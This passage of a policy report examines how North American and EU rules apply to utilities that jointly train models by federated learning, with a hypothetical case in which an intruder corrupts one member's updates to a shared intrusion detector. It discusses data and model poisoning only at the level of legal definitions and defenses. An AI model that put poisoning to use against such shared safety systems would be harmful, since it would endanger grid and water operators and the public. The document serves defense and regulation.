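None of the current rules were written for utilities that train a model together. They cover parts of the problem, such as control room security or the duty to report an attack, and mostly treat each company separately. The EU's AI Act is the only binding text discussed here that mentions poisoning, and its duties for critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027.

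| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards (US and much of Canada) | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid and large power plants | In force, with network monitoring phased in from 2028 to 2031 |
| Water risk assessments (US) | Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | In force, with the second five-year round ending this month |
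| Federal incident reporting law, CIRCIA (US) | Operators in 16 critical sectors, probably excluding many small ones | Passed in 2022, but the duties depend on a final rule from CISA |
| New York order on AI use | Electric, gas and water utilities under the state's utility regulator | First reports fell due in mid-November 2026 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium and large companies in energy, water and other sectors | In force through national laws, many of them late |
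| Electricity cybersecurity network code (EU) | Companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border electricity flows | In force since June 2024, taking effect in stages |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Providers and users of AI safety components, among others | Apply from 2 December 2027 |

### The North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC for this role in 2006 under the Federal Power Act, according to a NERC filing on AI. FERC must approve each standard, and a company that violates one can be fined more than $1 million a day.

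The standards don't cover local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that serve homes and businesses, because the Federal Power Act excludes it. On the high-voltage grid, a computer generally counts as a protected asset only if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecasting model on an office server would probably not meet that test, even though low demand estimates contributed to California's outages in 2020. A detector that monitors access to a control center's network would probably be covered, because the standards also apply to systems that control or monitor electronic access.

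Companies then rate their systems as high, medium or low impact, and most of the detailed duties apply to high- and medium-impact systems. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger rules for low-impact systems, including authentication of remote users, because of the risk of a coordinated attack through many small sites (FERC, 2026). The same concern applies to a group of organizations that train a model together.

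#### Is a fellow participant a vendor?

The supply chain standard, CIP-013, requires companies to assess the security of their vendors before they buy equipment, software or services for protected systems. A company that runs the coordinator and supplies the detector would normally count as a vendor, but another utility that sends updates might not. The explanatory notes to the first version describe vendors as organizations contracted to supply a company's systems and related services, and exclude other grid companies that provide reliability services. So a utility could comply with CIP-013 by vetting the software company without assessing the participants whose updates shape the detector.

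FERC ordered changes to the supply chain rules in September 2025. According to Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*, some utilities had sent security questionnaires to suppliers and then ignored the answers, or noted the bad ones without following up. The revised standard must require utilities to reduce the risks they find. That requirement would be a useful example for a training group, since a questionnaire alone does little to keep out a member with weak security.

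According to Johnson's *2025-06 Project Update* (2026), NERC was drafting the new versions in May 2026. *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, by Fortress Information Security, which sells supply chain security, describes the proposal as covering more equipment and requiring more frequent reassessment. FERC's order (2025) sets a deadline of March 2027, 18 months after it was issued, but FERC's press release counts the 18 months from the date the order took effect, about two months later.

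#### Monitoring and model changes

CIP-015 requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks for intruders who have got past the perimeter. A shared intrusion detector like the one built at Delft could be one way to do this. The standard also requires companies to protect their monitoring data from unauthorized changes or deletion. NERC did not have machine learning in mind, but this requirement also protects a detector's training data if a utility trains it on those records.

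According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, control centers must comply with the first version of the standard from October 2028. The second version, which FERC approved on 10 August 2026, adds more systems in stages until October 2031. Dragos, which sells network monitoring, found adequate monitoring at only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed.

NERC's *CIP-015-1* has two gaps that matter for joint training. It exempts companies that have neither high-impact systems nor medium-impact systems with outside network connections. FERC (2025) also made clear that the monitored environment does not include a company's whole network, so the monitoring may miss the copies of plant readings that analysts keep on office networks to train models.

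It is also unclear whether retraining a model counts as a software change under CIP-010, which requires companies to authorize and document changes to the software on protected systems. New model parameters change how a detector behaves, but the installed program may keep the same version number. *AI in the Control Room*, published by the training company HSI, notes that the CIP standards were not written for AI that learns or changes often. A utility that documents each new model as a software change avoids this question and has a record to consult after an intrusion.

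In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It offers advice to control rooms but creates no duties.

### Water systems and federal incident reports

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, write an emergency plan, and review both every five years. The assessment must cover computers and automated systems, so it should include a model that helps run the plant. The smallest of these systems had until the end of June 2026 to complete their second assessments and have until the end of December to update their plans.

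The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Covered water systems certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the work but do not submit the assessment. The law does not apply to systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, which make up about four-fifths of the country's community water systems.

Several federal reporting rules overlap:

- **CIP-008.** Grid companies have to report an incident that compromises a protected system within one hour of deciding that it meets the criteria. For certain failed attempts, they have until the end of the next day.
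- **The Department of Energy's emergency form.** Utilities have one hour to report a cyberattack that interrupts operations and six hours for one that could affect the reliability of supply.
- **CIRCIA.** The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require reports to CISA within 72 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024, in a form that covers water systems serving more than 3,300 people. Fortress Information Security was still covering the industry's feedback in July 2026, so the duty had probably not begun by then.

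These duties depend on harm, or a threat of harm, to a system or service, not on whether someone corrupted a model. A utility that found and discarded a corrupted update from another member would probably not have to report it.

### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into their use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. It listed cyberattacks, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" among the risks and will compare the policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

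The order defines AI to include machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments," which covers demand forecasting models and anomaly detectors as well as chatbots. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid promised to provide the inventory. Con Edison described uses such as customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early.

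Regulators cannot supervise shared models if they don't know which utilities use them, although an inventory doesn't stop an attack. The commission could find out by adding questions to the next report about who else contributes to the model and who runs the coordinator.

### European rules

The NIS2 Directive sets general cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors, including electricity, heating, drinking water and wastewater. It normally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. Governments can add smaller companies, such as the only provider of an essential service.

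Covered companies must manage the security of their supply chains, including their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. As under CIP-013, a company that runs the coordinator clearly counts as a supplier or service provider, but a fellow participant might not. Management must approve the security measures and can be liable for breaches of these rules. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

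Directives take effect through national laws, which were due by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not reported full adoption. A group with members in several EU countries therefore needs to check each country's law.

The network code on cybersecurity for electricity adds rules for companies whose failure could affect cross-border flows. National authorities identify these companies using an index of how much damage an attack on each could do. The companies have to assess their risks, meet common security requirements, including for procurement, and report serious attacks within four hours of recognizing that they are reportable. Much of this will take years, because grid operators' associations first have to develop the methods and the list of requirements.

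#### Which models count as high-risk?

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory recitals, adopted in 2024, describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. They give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components that serve only cybersecurity.

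By this test, a shared detector that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main would probably be high-risk, but one that looks only for intruders in network traffic probably would not, even though missing an intruder could be just as dangerous. Demand forecasts are harder to classify, but most are probably outside the high-risk rules because they don't directly protect anything. Many of the maintenance models in the federated experiments are probably outside the rules for the same reason.

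#### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)."

The last definition is narrower than the one in NIST's taxonomy, which includes corrupted updates. One could argue that each round's shared model is a pre-trained component for the next round, but the text is unclear on this. A dishonest participant is also an authorized party, unlike an intruder who has taken over an honest participant. A provider that wants to be safe should defend against both kinds of attacker, since the coordinator usually can't tell them apart.

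Article 10 requires training data to be, as far as possible, free of errors, and requires the provider to know where the data came from. A provider that uses federated learning never sees the data, so it would have to rely on the participants' assurances or on checks at their sites, such as the physical rules tested on water plants. Providers of infrastructure systems can assess their own compliance, so no independent body has to examine how well those checks work.

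The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards on how to comply were late.

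### Official guidance and IEC 62443

Regulators and security agencies have given more specific advice than lawmakers have, but utilities don't have to follow it unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

CISA and its partner agencies organized their December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology around four tasks: understanding AI, deciding whether a plant needs it, setting up governance and testing, and building in safety and security. They advise operators to ask vendors how their products use AI and to keep people responsible for safety decisions. They also favor designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outsiders lasting access to the network. Federated learning only partly fits this advice, because the plant sends updates out but also has to bring new models in. It therefore needs a controlled way to receive and test them.

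US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025. It covers the risks of untrustworthy data from suppliers, deliberately poisoned data, and data that gradually stop matching reality. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using checksums to detect changes, and digitally signing approved revisions. They list federated learning among the techniques that protect privacy, which is accurate, but a utility that adopted it on this advice alone would still have to deal with corrupted updates.

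NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also from 2025, is the only one of these documents to cover poisoned updates in detail. It reviews robust aggregation rules and warns that stronger attacks can still defeat them. Its definitions would also help members agree in a contract on what counts as poisoning.

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for industrial control system security, with separate parts for plant owners, service providers and equipment makers. An owner divides the plant into zones with similar security needs, controls the connections between them, and assigns each zone one of four security levels based on the kind of attacker it has to withstand. The link between a participant and the coordinator would be one of those connections.

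A consortium could require companies to reach a particular level before joining, which would give it a common test for members in different countries. But the series covers the security of control systems and not the accuracy of training records, so a plant could pass with a flow meter that reads 5% low.

### Four utilities and one detector

Suppose four utilities together train a detector that flags unusual commands on their control networks, whether from intruders or faulty controllers. The two American utilities, both in the same state, are a transmission company with a high-impact control center and a town water system serving 3,000 people. The other two, both in one EU country, are an electricity distributor with 2,000 employees and a water company with 40 employees and €6 million in turnover. A European software company runs the coordinator and supplies the detector. An intruder takes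 over the town's computer, and two months later the software company notices that the town's updates were corrupted.

No rule clearly requires anyone to vet the town. CIP-013 requires the transmission company to assess the software company, and NIS2 requires the distributor to do the same. From December 2027, the software company may also have duties under the AI Act, if the detector counts as a safety component because it also looks for faulty controllers. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any outside party that supplies components or services for it, so the company and the town would have to decide whether an update counts as a component or service.

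In practice, the software company is best placed to do the vetting because it deals with all four members. The transmission company and the distributor can require it in their contracts and ask to see the results.

**Reporting.** Each party has a different deadline, and the town, where the intrusion happened, may have none.

| Party | Main rule | First report |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission company | CIP-008 | One hour after deciding that the incident qualifies |
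| Town water system | No general federal rule | Depends on state law |
| Electricity distributor | NIS2 and perhaps the network code | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident, or four hours after recognizing a qualifying attack under the code |
| Small water company | Usually outside NIS2 | Voluntary |
| Software company | AI Act from December 2027, if the detector is high-risk | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |

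State law can fill part of the gap. Since 2025, for example, New York has required municipalities to report cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The deadlines also start only when a company learns enough to act. Here the software company is the only member that knows about the corrupted updates. If the detector went into service during the two months, the transmission company may have a compromised monitoring system without knowing it. Under secure aggregation, even the software company might know only that something in the combined update was wrong, not who sent it.

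The contract should therefore require notice to every member within hours of a suspected corrupted update, even if it has done no harm. It should also require members to keep each round's training records so that someone can trace the problem later.

If the software company had rejected the first bad update, NIS2 would probably treat the event as a near miss, which companies may report voluntarily. Without a report, the authorities might not know about the intruder in the town's network, who could then attack something else.

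Liability depends on who suffered the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective detector contributed to an injury in the EU, the software company could owe compensation even if it wasn't careless and an intruder also contributed. The directive covers harm to individuals, not a utility's financial losses. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on national law.

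In the United States, an injured customer would usually have to prove negligence, and courts often protect utilities from large claims after a blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, because his landlord held the contract for electricity in that part of the building.

The contract among the four utilities would mostly decide how they split the losses. Suppose the corrupted detector costs the members €2 million in repairs and extra staff. If they share losses in proportion to the records they contribute, and the town contributed 2%, it pays €40,000 and the other members pay for the rest of the damage caused by its weak security. If the member at fault has to pay everything, the town could not afford it and might never have joined. Capping each member's liability and jointly insuring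 the rest is probably the most workable compromise, and an insurer would have its own reasons to check the members' security.

Local retraining was the best single defense in the Karlsruhe experiment, but a utility that retrains its copy could become legally responsible for the whole detector. Under the AI Act, a user that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The software company can prevent this shift by planning for local retraining when it first assesses the system's compliance.

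### Should there be new binding rules?

The main argument for acting now is that infrastructure is hard to change later. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) compares AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some human labor, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want governments and companies to adopt resilience measures before the cost of reversing course becomes prohibitive.

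Lee (2026), the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their own control networks, and he calls for strict governance. His company profits from monitoring, but the gaps in the NERC and water rules support his point.

Rulemaking is slow, which is another reason to start early. FERC ordered the standard on internal network monitoring in January 2023, and the last sites have to comply in October 2031, almost nine years later. If work on rules for joint training started today and took as long, the last sites would have to comply in about 2035.

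Opponents can point out that utilities hardly use federated models yet, so regulators would be writing rules for a practice they have not seen. Costs also fall hardest on small systems. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the policy within months. Legal duties can also be delayed when they are set before the technical standards are ready, as happened with the AI Act.

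A detailed legal requirement could also make models worse. For example, a regulator might have required the trimmed mean because it resists corruption in theory, but it did far worse than plain averaging in some of the SecureDyn-FL tests. A law should not choose an aggregation rule while researchers still disagree on the right one for participants with very different data.

These objections are strong against technical requirements but weak against a duty to disclose. Regulators could require members of a training group to report that the group exists, who runs the coordinator, and any corrupted update they find, even if it did no harm. Because there are so few groups, this would be a small burden, and it would produce the evidence that both sides now lack. Without a new law, NERC could also state in the revised CIP-013 whether a utility that contributes updates to a shared model counts as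 a vendor.
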